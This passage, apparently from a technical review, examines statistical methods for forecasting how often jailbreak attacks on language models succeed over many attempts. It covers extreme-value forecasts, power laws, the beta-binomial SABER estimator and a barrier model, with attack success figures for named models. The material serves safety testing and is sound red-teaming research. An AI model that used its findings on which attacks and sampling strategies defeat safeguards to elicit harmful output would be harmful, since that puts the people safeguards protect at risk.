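This answers the example but not the concern that the method can fail without the tester noticing. Goodfellow had already accepted that a tester who knows the cause of the masking can remove it, but the correction doesn't help if the cause is an unnoticed rounding error. The risk of masking is more obvious when a defence introduces it, but an undefended network can also have saturated units. A tester can partly guard against masking by running an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack. If the attack finds an error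 at a distance below the CLEVER score, the score is too high.

In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) judge that methods like CLEVER scale well and often give tight estimates but provide no formal certificate. The lack of a certificate is not in dispute, but the claim of tight estimates fits the comparisons with attacks better than the comparison with exact values, where the estimates were off by about a third in either direction.

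### From the highest scores in a test to the riskiest query in use

Extreme value theory can also extrapolate across inputs. A developer may have tested 1,000 queries on a language model that will receive 100,000, and want to know how dangerous the worst of the 100,000 will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts this from the test queries that came closest to causing harm.

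They measure each query by its elicitation probability, which is θ with the query as the input, each sampled response as an attempt and the unwanted behaviour as success. Importance sampling can estimate it for a single query when it is very small. Jones and colleagues then convert it into an elicitation score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log θ)

A θ of 0.0001 gives a score of −2.22, 0.01 gives −1.53, and 0.5 gives 0.37. The conversion maps the range from 0 to 1 onto all real numbers, so every extrapolated score corresponds to a valid probability.

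Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. If the highest scores behave like draws from a Gumbel distribution, S falls exponentially, and its logarithm is a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The tester ranks the test queries, takes the ten highest scores and fits a and b by ordinary least squares. The score that one query in n should exceed, which serves as the forecast for the highest of n queries, follows from setting S = 1/n:

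ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line passes through θ = 0.0001 at the tenth-highest query (S = 0.01) and θ = 0.01 at the highest (S = 0.001). Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in queries halves −log θ, as this one did. The forecast for the highest θ is therefore 0.1 among 10,000 queries and 0.32 among 100,000. The developer would expect one of the 100,000 queries to work about a third of the time, although no query in the test worked more than 1% of the time.

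Jones and colleagues argue for a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls as a power law in the computation used to train it. They reason that taking the best of more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −log θ for the best query might fall in the same way.

Even if maxima approach a Gumbel distribution, the tail of the scores may not be straight over a long range. If the scores were normally distributed, for instance, the line through the top 1% and top 0.1% would put the top 0.001% at 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, when the true figure is 4.3. The forecast would overstate the risk, and the error would grow at longer ranges.

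### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to get the answer out of the model under test. The researchers used small subsets of these queries as tests and larger ones as simulated deployments. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. The base models are closer to being undefended, but the published averages combine all four.

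The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, which makes −log θ log-normal. The table shows each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Fit to ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest θ among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with θ above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
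| Chance of at least one harmful output, with one response per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest θ, the tests had 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The fit to the ten highest scores underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

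The forecasts for at least one harmful output extended to 500,000 queries. Each question had only 100,000 different queries, so these simulated deployments contained repeats.

Most of these figures concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which the tester can calculate from the model's next-token probabilities without sampling. That probability is often tiny, and a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest θ in deployment had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest θ in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. When some deployment query had a θ above 0.5 but no test query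 did, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases.

This result is the most encouraging for practical use, but the largest deployment covered only 10,000 queries and the model had safety training. An undefended model would probably answer some test queries nearly every time, leaving little to forecast.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could pick the better of two sources of attacks. A tester who wants the query with the highest θ can spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a better, more expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They can therefore detect large differences but are little better than guessing for small ones.

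### When the straight line misleads

A slope fitted to ten values is imprecise. If the tail is exponential, the forecast increase per tenfold rise in queries has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example above, one standard error either way from this source alone gives a range of 0.16 to 0.48 for the forecast at 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set, and list uncertainty estimates as future work.

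The method also assumes that the ten highest scores belong to the part of the distribution that determines the worst case. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses an unusual phrasing that works every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of these, and its ten highest scores may still lie on a straight line. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about five. The forecast would be 0.32 when the true highest θ was 1, and nothing in the test data would reveal the error.

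Finally, the test and deployment queries must come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model's responses. An attacker who runs GCG searches for the most effective prompt, so even a perfect forecast of the riskiest among 100,000 ordinary queries could far underestimate what that attacker achieves.

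## Predicting the success of many attempts from differences between inputs

When an attacker can keep trying, the hardest inputs determine how quickly the success rate approaches 100%. If each attempt on an input succeeds independently with probability θ, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − θ)^k, which falls exponentially with k. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of θ = 1%, for which 90 attempts raise the chance of success to about 60%. After 900 attempts, it would be 99.99%.

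The average over many inputs rises much more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed data from two earlier studies. One had language models attempt competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each, and the other made up to 10,000 attempts to jailbreak chat models on each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Write ASR@k for the share of inputs on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. For nearly every model, the data followed a power law:

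−log(ASR@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

Once ASR@k is near 1, −log(ASR@k) is almost equal to the failure rate, 1 − ASR@k. The exponent b then determines how quickly the failure rate falls as k grows. For the jailbreaking data, b ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini, so a tenfold increase in attempts removed between 45% and 68% of the remaining failures.

The curve fitted to GPT-4o corresponds to success on 55% of requests within 100 attempts, 79% within 1,000 and 91% within 10,000. If every request had the same θ, chosen to give 55% success within 100 attempts, only about three requests in 10,000 would still be unsuccessful after 1,000 attempts, rather than 21%. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each request separately, its failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, and the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

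### How exponential curves add up to a power law

For example, suppose half of all inputs have θ = 0.1, a quarter have θ = 0.01, an eighth have θ = 0.001, and so on. The table gives the share of all inputs on which every attempt fails.

| Attempts | Inputs still unbroken |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 8% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the failure rate, so the failure rate follows a power law with b = 0.30. After 1,000 attempts, the attack has succeeded on almost all inputs with θ = 0.1 or θ = 0.01. Almost all remaining failures come from the quarter of inputs with θ of 0.001 or less, which a tester making one attempt per input would hardly have noticed.

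Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose that for small θ, the density of θ across inputs is close to C·θ^(b−1), with C and b positive. Then for large k:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and it affects only the constant. The formula comes from replacing (1 − θ)^k with e^(−kθ), which is nearly the same when θ is small, and averaging over the density. The failure rate is then the integral of C·θ^(b−1)·e^(−kθ). Substituting u = kθ moves k^(−b) outside the integral, and the remaining integral is Γ(b). Inputs with θ well above 1/k contribute almost nothing, because at least one attempt on them almost certainly succeeds.

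The converse also holds under mild conditions. If the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must be proportional to θ^(b−1). With b = 1, the density is flat near zero. For example, if θ is uniform between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). With b below 1, as in all the jailbreaking fits, the density rises towards zero, and very hard inputs are common enough to slow the decline in the average failure rate.

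The theorem does not involve the density at larger θ, so two models with the same exponent may have very different success rates on a first attempt, and two with the same first-attempt rate may have different exponents.

### The exception of Llama 3 8B

In the jailbreaking data, the failure rate against one model, the instruction-tuned version of Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B, fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of θ. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the decline in the average failure rate.

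The average failure rate over a finite set of inputs cannot follow a power law forever. The average over 159 requests is a sum of 159 exponential curves, and the one that falls most slowly eventually determines its shape. If the smallest θ is 0.001, the failure rate falls exponentially from a few thousand attempts onwards. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which presents another model of repeated jailbreaking, calls one divided by the smallest θ the "resolution budget" of a dataset. For the other models, the exponential decline evidently began beyond the range of the fitted curves.

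The exception matters because undefended models should resemble the easily broken Llama more than they resemble the other chat models. A tester who fitted a power law to the early attempts on such a model would overestimate how many inputs remain unbroken after later attempts.

It is unclear why so many other distributions have the right shape near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to pursue and report a pattern as neat as a power law. If so, the exponent depends on the choice of test questions as well as on the model.

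### Three ways to extrapolate badly

A tester usually has far fewer attempts than the attacker will make, and may see no successes on inputs that the attacker would eventually break. These inputs matter most, and the obvious way to predict the success rate after N attempts can miss them. That method records s successes in n attempts on each input, estimates θ as s/n, and averages 1 − (1 − s/n)^N over the inputs. An input with θ = 0.005 has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. Its estimated θ would then be zero, and the method would predict that it never fails, although 1,000 attempts would break it with probability 99.3%.

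An unbiased formula estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts from n recorded attempts, if k is no larger than n. If s of the recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that a random selection of k recorded attempts contains a success. For example, with one success in 100 attempts, a selection of 50 contains it half the time. The formula cannot extrapolate to more attempts than were recorded.

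Another common method is to plot success against attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several faults in this method. The plotted points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. This violates ordinary regression's assumption that errors are independent and have equal variance. The line may also capture a trend that holds only for small numbers of attempts.

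Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k^0.8 + 0.1/k^0.2. It is 100% at k = 1 and 21% at k = 10, and a straight line through these two points on log-log axes predicts 0.9% at k = 1,000. The actual rate is 2.9%, because the second term, which hardly affected the first few attempts, accounts for most of the failures by then. At k = 10,000 the prediction is too low by a factor of nine.

In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, regression often predicted success rates above 100%, partly because the version they describe fits a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate itself. The power law of Schaeffer and colleagues instead implies a straight line for the logarithm of −log(ASR@k), so its predicted success rates can never exceed 100%.

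Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed fitting the distribution of θ and calculating the curve from it. On synthetic data, the relative error in b with this method was about a tenth of the error with regression. However, the method sorted the observed success rates into bins before fitting, and Kazdan and colleagues found that this binning puts too much weight on very small θ. As a result, the method consistently underestimated success at large k.

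### The beta-binomial model

Kazdan and colleagues fit the distribution directly to the counts. They assume that θ varies across inputs according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density:

θ^(α−1)·(1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

The constant B(α, β) makes the total probability one. The mean of θ is α/(α + β). Near zero, the density is proportional to θ^(α−1), so by the theorem, α is the exponent of the power law. When α and β are both below 1, the density is high near 0 and 1, much like the split model in the opening section, where every attack either always or never worked.

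If θ has this distribution and the attempts on each input are independent, the probability of s successes in n attempts is:

C(n, s)·B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

This is the beta-binomial distribution. The tester chooses the α and β that make the observed counts on all inputs most probable. The number of attempts can differ between inputs.

Suppose the fit gives α = 0.4 and β = 4, so the average θ is 9%. If every input had that θ, fewer than one in 10,000 would survive 100 attempts, but the model predicts that 26% survive. It also predicts that an input that has survived 100 attempts has about a 60% chance of breaking within the next 900, because its θ may be small but positive.

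Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on recorded attempts at mathematics problems, programming problems and jailbreaks, using 10,000 attempts on each item to establish the true success rates. Its predictions were closer to those rates than the other methods' predictions across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of theirs.

They also choose which input to try next, always taking the one with the fewest successes so far and, among ties, the one with the fewest attempts. They do this because knowing whether θ is 0.25 or 0.75 helps little in predicting success at large k. For a simple estimator, they show that the ideal number of attempts on an input is proportional to √(θ(1 − θ)^(2k−1)), which is largest at θ = 1/(2k). To predict success within 1,000 attempts, a tester should therefore concentrate on inputs that break about once in 2,000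 attempts. The procedure helped most on synthetic data with a few very hard inputs among many easy ones, and little when most inputs were hard.

### SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same model to jailbreaking and derive a shortcut from it. They call the method SABER, for "scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk". Under the Beta assumption, the failure rate after N attempts is approximately c·N^(−α), where c depends on α and β. After n attempts it is c·n^(−α). Dividing one by the other removes c:

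ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

The tester measures ASR@n directly and needs only α from the fit. The factor 1 − ASR@n is the share of inputs that withstood all n attempts, and (n/N)^α is the share of those that should also withstand N attempts.

Suppose a tester makes n = 100 attempts on each input, finds ASR@100 = 70% and fits α = 0.4. For N = 1,000, the factor (100/1,000)^0.4 is 0.398, so about 40% of the inputs that withstood 100 attempts should also withstand 1,000. Since 30% of inputs withstood 100 attempts, about 12% of all inputs should withstand 1,000, and the predicted success rate is 88%.

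This prediction depends heavily on the exponent α. It would be 81% with α = 0.2 and 95% with α = 0.8. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that success grows faster when α is larger, although they say the opposite in one passage. An error in α also matters more the further the tester extrapolates. If α could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the predicted share of survivors ranges from 9% to 15% after 1,000 attempts, but from 0.3% to 1.9%, a sixfold difference, after a million.

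The tester can also turn the formula round to find how many attempts would reach a target success rate τ:

N ≈ n·((1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ))^(1/α)

In the example, reaching 95% would take about 8,800 attempts per input. With α = 0.8, about 940 would be enough.

The shortcut requires n to be well above β, because the failure rate approaches a power law only after enough attempts. For smaller n, Feng and colleagues correct the shortcut by adding β + (α − 1)/2 to both n and N.

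### How accurate SABER was

Feng and colleagues used the same 159 HarmBench queries as the older jailbreaking data. They ran three automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. One attack randomly changes characters in the query, one uses a trained model to generate text to add after the query, and one uses another trained model to rewrite the query. Two judges decided whether each response was harmful: a classifier trained for HarmBench, and GPT-4.1 mini with written instructions. This makes twelve combinations of attack, target model and judge.

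They ran each attack 10,000 times on each query to establish the true rates. They then drew 100 of those attempts at random, predicted ASR@1,000 from them, and repeated this five times. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the naive method, which takes s/n as θ.

The table gives the results for the HarmBench judge, in per cent. The average θ is calculated from the fitted α and β.

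| Attack | Target | Average θ | α | True ASR@1,000 | SABER | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes | GPT-4.1 mini | 15 | 0.37 | 92.62 | 89.44 | 77.23 |
| Character changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.81 | 97.55 | 96.40 | 81.13 |
| Generated text | GPT-4.1 mini | 27 | 0.16 | 75.16 | 74.28 | 63.40 |
| Generated text | Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 1.44 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Rewritten query | GPT-4.1 mini | 20 | 0.99 | 99.97 | 99.71 | 97.48 |
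| Rewritten query | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.64 | 98.66 | 96.37 | 86.54 |

SABER's largest error was 6.05 percentage points, for character changes against GPT-4.1 mini with the other judge. It predicted a rate of 82.54%, and the true rate was 88.59%. The naive method's largest error was 22.58 points, for the same attack and judge against Llama.

The averages include six easy combinations, out of twelve, in which the true success rate was above 97% and SABER had little room to overshoot. SABER also outperformed the naive method in the other six, where a forecast is most needed, with a mean error of 2.5 points compared with 17.3.

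SABER also tended to underestimate the success rate, doing so in nine combinations and overestimating it in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this bias and leave its cause to future work. Underestimating the rate is the worse error in a safety test because it makes the model look more robust than it is.

Smaller tests were still useful. With 50 attempts per query, the mean error at 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points, and with 200 it was 1.3. When Feng and colleagues used only 40 of the 159 queries, the error rose to 2.9 points. Their simulations suggest that for a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, about ten attempts on each of 1,000 inputs give the most precise α. Kazdan and colleagues instead take the set of inputs as given and concentrate their attempts on the difficult ones. A tester who can easily find more inputs should add them before making more attempts on each one.

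The inverse formula was less accurate. From 200 attempts per query, Feng and colleagues predicted how many attempts would be needed to reach a 95% success rate in three combinations. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The last case hardly tests extrapolation, since the true number is only 23 more than the 200 attempts already made.

### Rankings that reverse

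The attack that works best on the first attempt may not work best after many. Against GPT-4.1 mini with the HarmBench judge, the generated text had the higher success rate on one attempt, but the character changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the character changes had succeeded on 93% of queries and the generated text on 75%.

The fitted distributions explain the reversal. For the generated text, α and β are both below 1 (0.16 and 0.44), so many queries have a θ near one and many others near zero. This attack breaks the easy queries almost immediately and then progresses slowly. The character changes rarely work on a given attempt, but they leave fewer queries with a θ near zero.

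The robustness ranking of models can also change with the number of attempts, which matters more to someone choosing between them. Under the character changes with the HarmBench judge, the fitted average θ is 5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for GPT-4.1 mini, so Llama looks about three times as robust on a single attempt. The fitted curves cross at around 50 attempts, and after 1,000 the attack had succeeded on 98% of queries against Llama and 93% against GPT-4.1 mini. With the other judge, the two models were nearly equal after 1,000 attempts, at 88.0% and 88.6%. For the remaining two attacks, the model that was more robust on one attempt was also more robust after 1,000, with either judge.

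A comparison of undefended models should therefore specify the number of attempts. A model with a low average θ and a high α suits settings where attackers get only a few tries, but a model with a low α may be preferable where they get thousands.

### When θ does not follow a Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a convenient choice, and nothing about language models requires it. *Escaping Alignment*, for instance, summarises requests by the mean and spread of −log θ, which makes θ log-normal if −log θ is normally distributed. Feng and colleagues tested the Beta assumption with two goodness-of-fit checks. Nine of the twelve combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. In the other three, they found signs of too many queries with success rates near zero or one.

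Accuracy did not depend closely on the result of these checks. The two cases that failed had prediction errors of 0.50 and 2.29 points, while the marginal case had the largest error, 6.05 points. Using the measured ASR@n probably helps here, because it corrects the level of the curve even when the fitted distribution is slightly wrong, although it cannot correct the curve's later slope.

Inputs on which the attack can never succeed are a more serious problem. The Beta distribution assigns zero probability to θ = 0, so the model predicts that the success rate will approach 100% as attempts increase. If a share π of inputs is unbreakable, the true rate levels off at 1 − π. In the worked example, SABER predicted 88% after 1,000 attempts, but if 20% of the inputs were unbreakable, the rate could never exceed 80%.

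Feng and colleagues give a version of the model that adds such a share, and Kazdan and colleagues also tried one. But a short test reveals little about π. An input with θ = 0.0001 has a 99% chance of surviving 100 attempts, so it looks the same as an unbreakable one. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate the problem with synthetic data in which half of the inputs have θ = 0.3 and the other half θ = 0. Spreading the attempts evenly produced estimates that were too high, and concentrating attempts on the hard inputs brought the estimates down to the true value of 50% much sooner.

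The assumption looks especially doubtful for image classifiers. If a verifier has certified an image, θ is zero under any attack that stays within the limit.

### What counts as another attempt

All these methods assume that the attempts on an input are independent and that θ stays fixed. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adapt to earlier responses. Such an attacker may raise θ with each failure and so succeed sooner than forecast. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that equal numbers of responses may take very different amounts of computation, since some attacks run other models or calculate gradients between attempts. A curve of success against attempts therefore doesn't show how success grows with computation.

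Repeated attempts can also be too similar. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that a hundred recorded attempts in their own experiment were effectively one attempt repeated, because neither the prompt nor the model's sampling varied. They recommend checking how many of the responses are distinct, although identical responses are expected from a filter that always returns the same refusal.

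A milder fault in the jailbreaking data of Schaeffer and colleagues is that the attempts were not fully independent, because the original experimenters worked in batches of 60 and stopped on each request after the first success. This does not affect the theorem, but Schaeffer and colleagues suspect it is why their two estimates of b agreed less well for jailbreaking than for mathematics.

Feng and colleagues drew both the short tests and the true rates from the same pool of separately sampled attempts. SABER's accuracy figures therefore show that the method extrapolates well when attempts are independent, but they do not test that assumption. The main results also cover only a tenfold extrapolation. Kazdan and colleagues point out that with 10,000 attempts per item, nobody can measure a θ below about 0.0001, and a company with millions of users may need forecasts that depend on much smaller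 values.

### From these fits to an undefended model

A fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, target, judge and set of queries. For character changes against Llama 3.1 8B, switching judges changed α from 0.81 to 0.54 and the true ASR@1,000 from 97.55% to 87.99%. A judge that occasionally misclassifies refusals as harmful responses also changes the shape of the curve, because even the hardest queries then appear to have a θ at least as high as the judge's error rate.

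The value of α depends just as much on the queries. The model that generates the added text had been trained on HarmBench against Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to one of the targets, Llama 3.1 8B. This training may partly explain its α of 1.44 against that target, and α could be lower on queries the model had not seen.

Both target models had also been through safety training. The closest evidence on models without it comes from mathematics, where Schaeffer and colleagues found power laws for all seven Pythia models they analysed, with exponents from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. Many inputs can therefore be very hard for a model even without safety training. But success in that study meant solving a competition problem, which is difficult for a small language model, whereas complying with a harmful request may be easy for an undefended model.

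## Separating variation in the prompt from variation in the response

An attacker who wants another attempt at a chat model can alter the prompt again or resend the same prompt to get a new response. The Beta model doesn't distinguish between the two, because Feng and colleagues assume that every attempt redraws the prompt, the response and the judge's verdict. The difference matters to a tester because a prompt that has failed nine times is worth resending only if it failed by chance, not because it is a bad prompt.

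Suppose an attacker makes N altered versions of a request and samples M responses to each. Write q for the probability that one response to a given version is harmful. All M responses to that version fail with probability (1 − q)^M. The average of this over versions is the chance that a randomly chosen version produces nothing harmful, and its Nth power is the chance that N independent versions all produce nothing harmful. So:

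ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [average over versions of (1 − q)^M]^N }

The per-input success rate θ is the average of q over versions. With M = 1, the term in square brackets equals 1 − θ, so the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − θ)^N for each request.

A request might have θ = 0.1 against two models. Every version of it succeeds with probability 0.1 against the first model, whereas one version in ten always succeeds against the second and the rest never do.

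| Versions and responses | Every version has q = 0.1 | One version in ten always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten versions, one response each | 65% | 65% |
| One version, ten responses | 65% | 10% |
| Ten versions, ten responses each | over 99.9% | 65% |

A tester who samples one response per version cannot tell the two models apart. Two responses per version are enough, for the same reason that two attempts per input reveal how θ varies.

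For a fixed total number of responses, new versions never do worse than repeats on average, because the average of (1 − q)^M is always at least (1 − θ)^M. The two are equal only if all versions have the same q.

### A barrier for each request and for each version

In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli borrows a formula from the physics of particles escaping over energy barriers:

q = e^(−a − h/T)

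Here T is the sampling temperature, and a is a barrier that stays the same however the attacker alters the request. Each version of the request adds its own random barrier h, which for a given request follows an exponential distribution with rate λ and mean 1/λ. Across requests, a and log λ are normally distributed. Five fitted numbers therefore describe a model under a particular attack: the mean and spread of a, the mean and spread of log λ, and the correlation between them.

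Averaging q over versions gives:

θ = e^(−a)·λT/(1 + λT)

For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open chat model, the mean of a was 1.81 and the mean of log λ corresponded to λ = 0.41. A request with these values has θ = 4.7% at T = 1. The best possible version of the request would succeed on only 16% of responses, because h cannot fall below zero.

Two other models show why the split matters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted means were a = 0.47 and λ = 0.14, so a few versions work well and most hardly work at all. For Gemma 2 9B they were a = 2.68 and λ = 2.5, so all versions work about equally rarely. On a request with these mean values, ten versions with one response each would succeed 55% of the time against Llama and 39% against Gemma. One version with ten responses would succeed only 28% of the time against Llama, but still about 39% against Gemma. The apparent order of the two models depends on what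 the tester redraws. (Biroli tuned the attack's strength separately for each model, so these figures do not show which model is more robust.)

If h is a property of the version, it should be fixed before the model starts writing. Biroli trained a linear predictor on Qwen2.5-3B's internal activations at the end of the altered prompt. On held-out requests, it explained 69% of the variance in log q between versions of the same request. A similar predictor explained only 19% for Gemma, but Gemma's log q differed so little between versions that much of the measured variance was sampling noise.

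### Changing the temperature

In the barrier model, temperature affects only the version's part of the barrier. If a version has success probability q(1) at T = 1, then at another temperature:

q(T) = e^(−a(1 − 1/T))·q(1)^(1/T)

With a = 1.81 and q(1) = 3%, the formula gives 0.55% at T = 0.5 and 5.3% at T = 1.5. Dividing the whole barrier by the temperature would instead give 0.09% and 9.7%.

Biroli tested this by attacking Qwen2.5-3B on 100 requests at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, using only the data from T = 1 to make the predictions. The prediction errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those from dividing the whole barrier by T.

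The formula cannot hold at every temperature, because it implies that the success rate always rises with T. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B and sampled 1,000 responses to each (*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*). The success rate peaked near T = 1 and fell sharply above it, as the responses became incoherent. This fall may not appear in the results if the judge often mistakes incoherent responses for harmful ones.

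### How well the barrier model extrapolates

Biroli's main experiments attacked the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models with 400 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each request had 100 versions, which differed by random noise in the model's numerical representation of the request. Each version had 300 responses, for a total of 12 million responses per model. Separate runs used 10,000 versions with one response each. Smaller grids, with 100 requests and 40 versions, covered Llama, Gemma and the Qwen2.5-7B base model. A check that used random character changes instead of noise gave different fitted numbers but the same shapes of distribution.

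Within the grid for Qwen2.5-3B, the five numbers reproduced the success rate for up to 100 versions and 100 responses with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting every request separately, which takes 800 numbers, reduced the average error only to 3.4 points.

The harder test was to fit on at most 100 versions and predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast was off (1 would be perfect), converted from reported errors averaged on a logarithmic scale. Two judges labelled the responses: Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, and the HarmBench classifier. In the rows marked "both", a response counted as harmful only if both judges labelled it harmful.

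| Model and judge | Barrier model | Beta model | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The barrier model was the most accurate in every row, but its fit used 30,000 responses per request, far more than a tester would usually have. The main test of SABER used 100.

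Its accuracy mostly carried over to new requests. Biroli fitted the model on a random half of the 400 requests and predicted the other half. With the two stricter sets of labels, the typical error was a factor of 1.05 to 1.16, compared with 1.27 to 1.61 for the Beta model. With Granite's labels on Qwen2.5-3B, both models were off by factors of about 3 and 4, because one or two requests determined the end of the curve.

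The model predicts a judge's verdicts, which may be far from actual harm. Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand without seeing the verdicts. Only 14% of the responses that Granite had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. Of the responses that both judges had passed, 3 of 96 were harmful. Both judges passed 3.8 million of the 4 million responses, so at that rate the harmful responses they missed would outnumber all those that either judge flagged. The temperature results also rely on Granite's labels, so they may reflect that judge's errors more than harm.

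### An exponent that drifts

Biroli's main claim against earlier work is that attack success does not follow a power law. In the barrier model, a request's total barrier, E = −log θ, is close to normally distributed across requests, which makes θ approximately log-normal.

After N versions with one response each, a request survives with probability about e^(−Nθ). Nearly all requests with θ well above 1/N have broken and nearly all those with θ well below 1/N have survived, so the survivors are roughly the requests with E above log N. Each tenfold increase in N raises this threshold by 2.3. In the upper tail of a normal distribution, each such step removes a larger share of the remaining requests than the step before, whereas under a power law every step would remove the same share.

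For example, suppose E has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The median request then has a θ of 0.7%, and about one request in six has a θ above 5%.

| Versions | Still unbroken | Power law through the first two values |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.08% | 1.3% |

The exponent rises by at most about 2.3/σ² for each tenfold increase in N, where σ is the standard deviation of E. When σ = 2, this limit is 0.6, and a rise of that size is easy to see. When σ = 4, it is 0.14, so a tester could easily mistake the curve for a power law over the range that most experiments cover. This may be why the power laws of Schaeffer and colleagues fitted so well.

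For Qwen2.5-7B, the exponent measured with HarmBench's labels rose from 0.13 at 30 versions to 0.24 at 100, 0.37 at 300, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. The barrier model gave 0.13, 0.23, 0.34, 0.48 and 0.63 at the same numbers of versions. No single request accounted for more than half of the survivors in this range, so a few very hard requests cannot explain the rise.

Much of the apparent conflict with the Beta model's mean error of 1.66 percentage points at 1,000 attempts comes from the scale of measurement. For character changes against GPT-4.1 mini, SABER's forecast of the success rate was three points too low. It therefore predicted that 10.6% of requests would remain unbroken, which is 1.4 times the true figure of 7.4%. The Beta model's errors in Biroli's tests were about this size. How far ahead the models forecast also matters. On Qwen2.5-3B, the barrier and Beta models were equally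 accurate up to about 300 versions and differed only beyond that.

A rising exponent would also explain why SABER usually underestimated the success rate, because a forecast with a fixed exponent overestimates how many requests remain unbroken.

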